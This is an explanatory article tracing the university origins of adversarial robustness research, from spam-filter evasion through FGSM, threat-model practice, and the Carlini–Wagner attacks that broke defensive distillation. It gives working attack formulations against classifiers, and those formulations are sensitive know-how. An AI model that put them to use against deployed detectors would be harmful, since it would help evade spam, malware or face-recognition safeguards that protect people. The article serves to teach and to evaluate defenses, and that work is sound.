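# University origins of adversarial robustness as a safety research field

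## What adversarial examples are and who first studied them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. In the best-known cases, a photograph is altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet an image classifier gives it an absurd label. Adversarial robustness is the study of whether a model still behaves correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail.

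Ordinary testing cannot settle that question because it draws test inputs at random from the same source as the training data and reports an average. Goodfellow (2018) pointed out in the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that an attacker can instead pick unusual inputs and, after finding one that works, send it every time. A model that misclassifies one test image in a hundred may still misclassify every image an attacker prepares.

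Between 2016 and 2020, university groups at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Tübingen, often with co-authors at Google, developed many of the methods researchers use to attack image classifiers and evaluate defenses. The subject had begun earlier with research on spam, and people in industry were involved almost from the start.

### Gradients, norms and access

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For an image, the input is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network passes this list through several layers of arithmetic to produce a score, called a logit, for each label. It then converts the logits into probabilities and returns the label with the highest probability.

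Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, which is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights (its adjustable internal numbers) shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient shows, for every pixel at once, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss.

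A changed image counts against the classifier only if its correct label stays the same. Researchers usually ensure this by capping the size of the change. The cap is called the perturbation budget and written ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner at Berkeley, covers attacks under three measures of size, known as ℓp norms. The ℓ0 norm counts the altered pixels, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. In a 28-by-28 image, which has 784 pixels, changing one pixel by 0.84 gives an ℓ0 size of 1 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.84, while changing every pixel by 0.03 gives sizes of 784 and 0.03. The ℓ2 size is 0.84 in both cases.

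No norm measures differences in meaning very well. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 that were only 2.83 apart in ℓ2 distance, while a 4 and a noisy but readable copy of it were 4.8 apart. The ℓ∞ norm correctly gave the 4 and its noisy copy the smaller distance, because it stops an attacker from concentrating the whole change on a few pixels to draw or erase a stroke. It became the most common choice for images.

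Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and wants. In a white-box setting the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute gradients directly, while in a black-box setting the attacker can only send queries and see the answers. Researchers have used "black-box" loosely, for very different amounts of access. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. Someone trying to get past a face recognition system at a secure building needs a targeted attack, because the system has to misidentify them as a person with access.

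Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one model tends to fool others that do the same task. A black-box attacker can therefore also train a substitute model, use its gradients to build adversarial examples, and send them to the real target.

### Spam filters

A statistical spam filter of the early 2000s gave each word a weight, positive if the word appeared mainly in spam and negative if it appeared mainly in legitimate mail. It added up the weights of the words in a message and blocked the message if the total passed a threshold. Spammers responded by padding their messages with words common in legitimate mail. Vendors disagreed about whether this worked, and their views depended largely on which kind of filter they sold.

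John Graham-Cumming, the programmer behind the POPFile filter, tried it and presented the results at a spam conference at MIT in January 2004. Graham-Cumming (2006) recounted in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that adding random words got only 0.04% of the messages through. A second attack did better by using feedback. Each message carried a remote image that revealed whether the message had arrived, and a second filter learned from these reports which words had helped. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, Graham-Cumming had a small set of words that could get a spam message past the filter. The attack was impractical, and blocking remote images defeated it.

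The same year, five computer scientists at the University of Washington formalized the problem in *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each change to a message makes it less valuable to the adversary, while getting it through brings a fixed gain. The adversary looks for the changes that bring the score under the threshold with the least loss of value, and gives up if that loss would exceed the gain. A spammer, for example, has no reason to edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything. The researchers then derived a filter that accounts for this strategy. Later researchers would run essentially the same search for a smallest change on images, altering pixels instead of words.

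Their adversary knew the filter completely, which Daniel Lowd, also at Washington, and Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research thought unrealistic. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied how much an attacker could find out through queries. A companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how much queries helped. They trained filters on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labeled. Without any feedback, an attacker who compared word frequencies in public collections of spam and ordinary English could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. With test queries, 30 words were enough. The query attack first swapped words between a spam and a legitimate message until it had a message barely on the spam side, then tried candidate words on that message one at a time. Adding random dictionary words made spam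 more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained them.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley, classified attacks on learning systems in general rather than only on spam filters. Huang, Joseph and colleagues at Berkeley, Intel, Microsoft and Tübingen restated and extended the scheme in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011). It classifies attacks by whether the attacker can influence the training data or only the inputs to a finished model, what sort of harm results, and whether the attacker targets particular inputs or any that will do. Adversarial examples are attacks on a finished model, which makes them a separate subject from poisoning, the corruption of training data.

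### Malware and photographs

All these filters were linear, meaning that the score was a weighted sum. By the early 2010s some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better, and for a while the evidence seemed to support them. *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli's history of the field, describes a 2013 study in which Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on 0.025% of the files. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one, so its failure revealed almost nothing about security. A few years later, defenders of image classifiers repeatedly made the same mistake.

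Battista Biggio and colleagues at the University of Cagliari, working with Blaine Nelson at Potsdam and with Šrndić and Laskov at Tübingen, then built an attack that did suit nonlinear models. Their 2013 paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, started from a malicious file and followed the gradient of the classifier's score downhill, toward "legitimate," while keeping the file within a maximum distance of the original. An optional term steered the search toward regions where legitimate files were common, since a classifier's score is unreliable where it had no training data. To simulate an attacker without access to the model, they trained a surrogate on similar data and attacked that. Both support vector machines (a standard type of classifier, which can be linear or nonlinear) and neural networks proved easy to evade.

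The paper that drew the attention of deep learning researchers had a different purpose. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were trying to understand what image networks had learned. Three of the seven authors worked at Google, three at New York University (one of them also at Facebook) and one, Ian Goodfellow, at the University of Montreal. They looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a classifier f return a chosen label l:

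minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Szegedy and colleagues could not solve this problem exactly for a neural network, so they added the label condition as a penalty to the quantity being minimized and used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization routine, to minimize the total. According to *Wild Patterns*, they expected the background or the shape of the object to change. The changes were instead nearly invisible. Their paper shows assorted photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labels as an ostrich after the alteration. They named such images adversarial examples.

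Random noise is much less effective than adversarial changes at causing errors. On MNIST, accuracy was still 51% with noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, while far smaller adversarial changes reduced it to zero.

They also measured how well adversarial examples transfer between networks, which depended heavily on the size of the change. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Adversarial examples made with the smallest changes that fooled the first network gave the second an error rate of only 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes by roughly half, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of the new size. The two networks had no training images in common, so the weakness could not be an accident of one training set.

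Who came first depends a little on what one counts. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the Szegedy paper, describes the two discoveries as concurrent. Biggio's paper appeared earlier in 2013 than Szegedy's, but Goodfellow's first written record of Szegedy's result is an email from 2012. Biggio and Roli object to dating the whole field from the work on deep networks. They have an obvious stake, but the earlier spam papers support their objection.

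### The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might sit in tiny pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), all by then at Google, argued instead in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

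The argument is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels and the score is a weighted sum of them, with every weight either +0.1 or −0.1. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.03. If the attacker raises the pixels with positive weights by 0.03 and lowers the others by 0.03, each pixel adds 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003 to the score, and all 1,000 together add 3. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, a shift from −1.5 to +1.5 raises the probability of a label from 18% to 82%. Random changes of ±0.03 mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.1. With 10,000 pixels, the deliberate attack moves the score by 30, although each pixel still changes by only 0.03.

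A deep network is not a weighted sum, but near any given image its gradient can play the part of the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the image, and the sign function keeps only whether the gradient at each pixel is positive or negative. The attack changes every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. It takes one gradient computation, whereas the L-BFGS method needed a long search.

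For a linear classifier, FGSM is the best possible attack under an ℓ∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A stronger network, trained on all ten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read the digits at ε = 0.25 because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. Using ε = 0.007, they also changed how GoogLeNet, a large Google network, classified photographs. Adding attacked images to the digit network's training cut its error rate against the same one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Researchers at MIT later replaced the single step with many small ones, in an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD).

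The linear view offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models. If their effect depends on a direction in the space of images, and different models trained for one task learn similar weights, then a direction that causes errors in one model will cause errors in the others. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving examples built for a deep network to two shallow classifiers. When both models were wrong, a linear classifier gave the deep network's wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near a stored pattern, did so 54.3% of the time. These results are decent support for the linear view, though Goodfellow and colleagues did not think it explained every mistake that transferred.

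Later measurements went against the literal form of the linearity explanation. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of images divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, whereas the literal explanation would put them in the same one. It also reports significantly more nonlinearity along the FGSM direction than along a random direction. FGSM can still work because the slopes in neighboring regions may point in roughly the same direction. The finding contradicts the picture of a deep network as a nearly flat surface around each image, but it is consistent with the argument that many small changes add up.

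### The university groups

The researchers who took up the problem after 2015 came from several disciplines. David Wagner's group at Berkeley, which included his doctoral student Carlini, worked in computer security. Wagner had found weaknesses in mobile phone ciphers and in WEP, the first encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, and had led a review of the source code of California's voting machines. The group brought from cryptanalysis the practice of trying to break other people's published designs.

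Aleksander Madry's group at MIT had a background in optimization and the theory of algorithms. The group formulated robustness as a single mathematical problem, minimizing the loss on the worst input the attacker may choose, which gave defenders a definite training objective.

At Stanford, Percy Liang's group applied statistical machine learning to adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett and David Dill applied formal verification, which proves properties of hardware and software. Zico Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon pursued a similar goal using convex optimization, a class of problems with reliable solution methods. The group sought to guarantee that no change to an input within a set limit would alter the output.

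Tübingen already had a link to the subject through Laskov and Šrndić. Some of the later work there came from Matthias Bethge's group, which studied vision in brains and machines and developed attacks that need only a model's final answer. The rest came from Matthias Hein's group, which worked on machine learning theory and helped build the standard attacks that many researchers now run on new defenses.

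## Stating what the attacker may do

The first step in evaluating a defense is to write down a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. *Schneider on Security*, a text on building secure systems, advises doing this before designing anything, because a defense built first may protect against the wrong adversary.

Two papers explain what the statement should contain for adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner based their advice on nine defenses accepted that year by a leading machine learning conference. They broke six completely and one partially. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a group of nine at Google Brain, MIT and Tübingen, including Carlini and Athalye, extended the advice.

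Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers need a threat model even if they have no real attacker in mind, because a scientific claim has to be falsifiable. If someone says only that a classifier is robust, a critic can refute the claim by painting over a whole photograph and pointing to the changed label, which teaches nobody anything. Alternatively, the defender can dismiss every counterexample as too large a change, so that nothing could count against the claim.

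Imagining an attacker also helps find rare failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding that input.

### Goals and capabilities

The attacker's goal determines which errors count. The defender of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an untargeted attack can succeed by getting a German shepherd labeled as a Doberman, an error that hardly matters. Athalye and colleagues therefore used targeted attacks there, each aiming for a randomly chosen wrong label. A defender should instead claim robustness to untargeted attacks, since preventing every wrong label is harder than preventing a particular one.

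Every threat model has to limit the attacker's capabilities. An attacker who could do anything might alter the network's weights, plant a back door during training or replace the image entirely, and defenses against adversarial examples do not address any of these attacks. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a measure of the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′.

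For images, D is usually an ℓp norm. Researchers dispute whether limits on this norm describe any realistic attacker, but they make robustness precise enough to measure. When every input feature is binary, counting the changed features (ℓ0) makes more sense than capping the size of each change. For malware, the size of the change may not matter at all, as long as the program still does its damage. Most work on images also assumes that the attacker can set pixel values directly, but the equivalent assumption may fail for malware or text.

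### Two measures of robustness

With the goal and the capabilities fixed, robustness has an exact definition. Carlini and colleagues give two common ones. The first is the worst-case loss within the budget:

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ such that D(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here f is the model, L is the loss, and E is the average over images x and their correct labels y. For each image, the formula uses the highest loss that any permitted change can cause, and it averages these losses over the images. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, the result is the share of images on which a perfect attacker would succeed, and robust accuracy is 1 minus that share.

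The second measure is the average smallest distance to an adversarial example:

E [ min D(x, x′) ], with the minimum over all x′ such that f(x′) ≠ y

For a targeted attack, the condition becomes f(x′) = t, where t is the label the attacker wants. Some papers report the median instead of the average.

The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose the smallest successful changes for five images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.08 on one model, and 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.12 on another. The average distance is 0.04 for both, but at a budget of 0.031 the first model has a robust accuracy of 60% and the second 20%.

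### Why both measures are approximations

The average over images can be estimated well from a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand, but finding the maximum or minimum for each image is difficult. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the attacker may change each number by up to 8 in either direction, each can take 17 values, and the number of permitted versions of the image has about 3,780 digits.

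There is probably no fast algorithm that can determine, for every network, whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance. Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved that this problem is NP-complete for networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common component that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) contains a similar proof for the worst-case loss.

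Even approximating the smallest distance is hard in general. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves this for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, no fast algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true smallest distance, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. These proofs concern the hardest possible networks, so a particular network may be easier.

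For very small networks, researchers have computed exactly how small a change can cause a wrong label. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, trained a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons on MNIST. For each of ten digits, they searched for the smallest change that would produce each of the nine wrong labels, using Reluplex, a program that can prove no closer adversarial example exists. Under the ℓ∞ norm, only 38 of the 90 searches finished in time. In those 38, the best attack then available had found examples at an average distance of 0.042, while the true minimum averaged 0.038. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because the attack had followed the gradient to a point where no small step helped, although a better solution existed elsewhere.

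An attack that misses the most harmful change gives too low a loss or too large a distance, and either error makes the model look more robust than it is. Ordinary test error has no such bias. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss under a given attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack. One ImageNet defense, which tried to clean images before classifying them, had 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used and 0% under a stronger one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure for the images tested.

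### What the attacker knows

Athalye and colleagues listed what a defender might reveal or withhold, instead of redefining loosely used terms such as "black-box". The list covered the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and training data, the random values a defense draws when it runs (or only their distribution), and query access, which could return logits or just the top label. In their view, a credible threat model gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries.

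Carlini and colleagues go further and assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. Cryptographers call this rule Kerckhoffs' principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy has everything except the key. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT included the rule among their design principles for computer systems in 1975, in a passage that Levchenko (2017) reproduced in *Principles* for a computer security course. They argued that outsiders can review a public design without weakening it, that skeptical users can check it for themselves, and that keeping a widely distributed system secret is unrealistic. They noted that some people used to military security would still hide the design, because secrecy makes a break-in harder and raises the risk of getting caught. Even those people generally agreed that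 the protection should not depend on secrecy.

An evaluation that assumes the attacker has full knowledge also covers attackers who know less, because a model that withstands the first also withstands the others. A model that withstands a less informed attacker may still fail against a fully informed one.

A defender may still keep a small secret, as cryptographers do with keys. Carlini and colleagues require that the secret be easy to replace if it leaks and that an attacker be unable to extract any information about it by sending queries. The secret can be random numbers drawn anew for each input, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second condition, because an attacker who expects outputs of 2.0 and 1.0 and sees 2.7 and 0.4 can subtract to find that the vector is 0.7 and −0.6.

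Model weights are a poor secret by this standard because replacing them requires retraining the model. A public contest gives some idea of how much hiding them helps. In *cifar10 challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) released the architecture and training code of a robust CIFAR-10 network but withheld its weights. The best transfer attack on their leaderboard reduced the network's accuracy to 63.39%. After they published the weights in December 2017, a standard 20-step PGD attack reduced it to 47.04%.

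At the other extreme, some papers assume an attacker who doesn't know there is a defense. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for this. Carlini and Wagner had used the assumption in 2017 to show that some defenses failed even against such a weak attacker. They later regretted not making that purpose explicit, and asked others to stop citing their paper in support of the assumption.

### Limits on computing

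A threat model should not artificially limit the attacker's computing. According to Athalye and colleagues, if two defenses are equally robust, but generating an adversarial example takes one second against the first and ten seconds against the second, the second is no more secure. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

Cryptography also depends on limits to computing, but on a different scale. Trying every 128-bit key takes about 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts, and an attacker who waits ten times as long is hardly any closer to finishing. A company can also enforce a cap on queries to its own service, but it can't limit how much computing attackers do on their own machines.

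One of the defenses tested in the 2018 study, designed by Xie and colleagues, resized each image at random to between 299 and 330 pixels a side and placed it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 pixels, giving 12,528 possible combinations. Xie and colleagues attacked the defense using a small fixed set of these, and the model still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had gotten right before the attack. They dismissed an attack over more combinations as "computationally impossible." Athalye and colleagues carried one out by averaging the gradient over random samples of the combinations, and accuracy fell to zero at ε = 0.031.

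### Making a claim testable

Suppose a paper says, "Our model resists attacks." Athalye and colleagues offer a model of something better: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. Their example leaves the dataset to context. With that filled in, and with numbers that fit the MIT network, the claim might read:

"On the CIFAR-10 test set, our model correctly classifies at least 47% of images when an attacker with full knowledge of the model and defense may change every pixel value by up to 8/255 (ℓ∞). Any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker."

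A critic can refute this with a file of 10,000 altered test images, all within the budget, of which the model gets fewer than 47% right. In the MIT contest, entrants submitted a file of altered images, and the organizers ran a script that checked whether the attack was valid before measuring the model's accuracy. They had also published a digital fingerprint of the secret model file so that anyone could confirm, after its release, that it hadn't been changed. The first white-box result, 47.04%, would have been consistent with the claim. In August 2018 Tianhang Zheng submitted two attacks that lowered accuracy to 45.21% and 44.71%, and either would have refuted it.

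An attack breaks a defense only if it stays within the defense's stated threat model. If a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 does not refute the claim, because such changes to a CIFAR-10 image can reach an ℓ2 size of 5.5. Carlini and colleagues consider such an attack useful research, since it may show that the defense has little practical value, but they do not count it as a break. Athalye and colleagues noted that the MIT training method gives only limited protection under other norms, but reported that they could not invalidate its ℓ∞ claim.

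If the claim leaves out any of its parts, the defender has a way to explain away a successful attack:

- **Dataset.** A defender whose model fails on CIFAR-10 can say that the claim was about MNIST. People can often still read an MNIST digit with ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable.
- **Norm.** An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a total ℓ2 change of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. If the defender later says that 8/255 was an ℓ2 budget, the permitted change shrinks by a factor of 55.
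- **Budget.** Without a value for ε, the defender can call any successful change too large. Some limit is necessary, because with ℓ∞ changes of 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.
- **Access.** The MIT network scored 63% with its weights hidden and 47% with them public. A defender who never said which case applied can quote the higher number.
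- **Goal.** If the attacker gets a cat labeled as a dog, the defender can reply that the model was only supposed to resist attacks aimed at a particular label.
- **Accuracy.** "Resists" is compatible with 47% and with 5%. The claim also has to say what the percentage is a share of. A model that gets 80 of 100 images right normally and 40 right under attack scores 40% of all images, but 50% of those it originally got right.

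A defender can also state all of these and still avoid refutation by tying the number to one attack. "47% under 20-step PGD" remains true even if someone invents a stronger attack. Figures on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defenses, have the same limitation. It lists 59.53% robust accuracy for one CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255, measured against a particular set of attacks. A claim about the model itself would have to cover every attack the budget allows.

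## Searching for the smallest change: the Carlini–Wagner attacks at Berkeley

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that defensive distillation, a way of training image classifiers, cut an attack's success rate on MNIST digits from 95.89% to 0.45%. Their evidence came from that one attack, and within a year Carlini and Wagner had built a stronger one that succeeded on every image they tried.

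### How defensive distillation works

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A large network labels the training images with its probabilities (for example, 80% a 7 and 20% a 1), and a smaller network learns from these "soft" labels. Papernot and colleagues, at Penn State, the University of Wisconsin and the US Army Research Laboratory, made the second network the same size as the first. They hoped soft labels would keep it from becoming overconfident, so that its output would change more gradually around each image.

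The method relies on the softmax, the last step of the network, which turns logits into probabilities:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ / T)

Z(x)ᵢ is the logit for label i. T is a constant called the temperature, normally 1, and a higher value brings the probabilities closer together. Training has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities as the new labels.
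3. Train a second network of the same design on these labels, again at T = 100.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify images.

Papernot and colleagues tested the result with an attack some of them had designed earlier, which picks out the most influential pixels and changes each by a large amount, altering at most 112 values per image. For 100 images from each dataset, they tried to make the network give each image all nine wrong labels in turn. Distillation reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 87.89% to 5.11% and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered images. The gradients also almost disappeared. With distillation, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without it. They took this as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to its input.

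### Why the attack failed

The gradients disappeared because distillation resets the temperature to 1 after training. During training, the softmax divides every logit by T, so the network learns logits about T times larger to reach the same probabilities. After the reset, the softmax no longer scales these logits down. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average total of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

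Suppose there are only two labels, and the logit of the correct one is higher by 5. The wrong label then has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.67%. Its probability rises at a rate of 0.0066 per unit of logit, which is enough for an attack to follow. Distillation at T = 20 would increase the gap to about 100, and the probability and the rate would both fall to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The 32-bit numbers used in most networks keep full precision only down to about 10⁻³⁸, and software often rounds anything much smaller to zero. An attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities then has no direction to move in and stays where it started.

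The network's answer depends only on which logit is largest. Multiplying all the logits by 20 doesn't change which one that is, so adversarial examples can be just as close as before. Papernot and colleagues had argued that the low sensitivity learned at a high temperature would survive the return to T = 1 because the weights stayed the same, though they said this needed further analysis. They overlooked that the network could make up for the high temperature with larger logits.

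Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, repaired the original attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and simplifying the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, changing 36 pixels on average, and 86% of the time against an ordinary network, changing 45. The comparison is a little unfair because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

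*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also made FGSM less successful. The same repair, dividing the logits by T, did not restore FGSM's success, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Building the attack

A repaired attack on one defense would not help much in testing the next. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for a method that would come close to the smallest possible change on any network. They started from the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed, which is to find the smallest change δ to an image x that makes the network return a chosen label t. The condition on the label is either met or not, so it offers no gradient to follow. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they turned it into a penalty, using a function f that is zero or less exactly when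 the network returns t:

minimize ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ)

Here ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change under the chosen norm, and the constant c sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the target label relative to keeping the change small.

Many functions could serve as f, and Carlini and Wagner compared seven. The table gives results for 1,000 MNIST attacks with randomly chosen target labels. The average sizes include only successful attacks, so a small size next to a low success rate may just mean that the attack failed on the hard cases.

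| What f is based on | Success rate | Average ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (the usual training loss) for the target label | 100% | 4.35 |
| Gap in probability between the target and its strongest rival | 44% | 3.22 |
| The same gap, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Gap in logits between the target and its strongest rival | 100% | 3.47 |
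| The same gap, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 |

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit gap. They wrote that the best function was three times better than the worst, and named cross-entropy, which most earlier papers had used, as the worst. But in their own results, cross-entropy never failed, and its changes were only 25% larger than the logit gap's. The functions based on raw probabilities did much worse. With a different method of keeping pixels in range, the probability gap needed changes more than four times as large as the logit gap did, and still failed a quarter of the time.

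Their explanation concerns the constant c. As an image moves from the original toward an adversarial example, the target's logit rises in almost a straight line, while its probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and then steep. If f is based on the probability, c has to be enormous before the search moves at all (it averaged about a million when f was the shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5). Once the curve steepens, the same c is far too large, and the search moves quickly toward the target label while doing little to keep the change small. The slope of the logit gap stays about the same, so a single value of c works from start to finish.

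They also applied this explanation to cross-entropy, but it fits less well there. Cross-entropy takes the logarithm of the probability, which undoes most of the flattening and may be why it always succeeded. It has a different weakness on distilled networks, where software that computes the probability before taking its logarithm may round the probability to zero. The logit gap avoids this because it doesn't use the softmax.

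The search also has to keep each pixel between 0 and 1. Cutting off out-of-range values after each step can disrupt optimizers that use momentum, and cutting them off inside f can leave a pixel stuck where the gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w, which can be any number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a pixel in range. For example, a w of 2 gives 0.98 and a w of −2 gives 0.02. For the logit gap this made little difference, with an average change of 3.47 using tanh and 3.41 when values were cut off after each step.

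With these choices, the ℓ2 attack is:

minimize ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

where f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

If c is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its label, while too large a c changes the label but alters the image more than necessary. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest c that worked, using 20 rounds of binary search. In their comparison of the seven functions, each round took 10,000 gradient steps, for a total of 200,000 steps per image, compared with one step for FGSM.

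κ controls how confident the wrong answer has to be. Suppose the target's logit is 12 and its strongest rival's is 9, so the rival's logit minus the target's is −3. With κ = 0, f equals 0 and can fall no lower, so the search only minimizes the size of the change. With κ = 20, f equals −3 and the search keeps increasing the target's lead until it reaches 20.

Finally, each pixel value has to be rounded to one of the 256 levels an image file can store. Rounding hardly affects an FGSM attack that shifts every pixel by 0.1, or about 25 levels, but it can ruin an attack that changes pixels by only a level or two. When that happened, Carlini and Wagner adjusted one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again, and this never failed.

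The ℓ0 norm gives no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it finds the pixel whose change contributed least, fixes that pixel at its original value, and runs again on the rest. It stops when changing the remaining pixels can no longer produce the target label.

The ℓ∞ norm has a different problem, because it depends only on the largest change. If two pixels have changed by nearly the same amount, the search alternates between them, reducing whichever change is larger while the other grows. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ. Whenever all the changes fall below τ, the attack lowers τ by 10% and continues.

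### Results

Carlini and Wagner tested their three attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and all three succeeded on every image. They then retrained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, but not the ImageNet network, with distillation at T = 100. Their attacks still succeeded 100% of the time, while every earlier attack they tried failed.

Distillation did make the attacker's changes somewhat larger. With random targets, the average ℓ2 change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner judged this to be of almost no value. The change nearly doubled on CIFAR-10, but 0.60 is still too small to see. Papernot and colleagues had found that raising the temperature from 1 to 100 cut the attack success rate on MNIST from 91% to 0.45%. Against Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, temperature had no visible effect on the size of the change needed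 (the correlation was −0.05).

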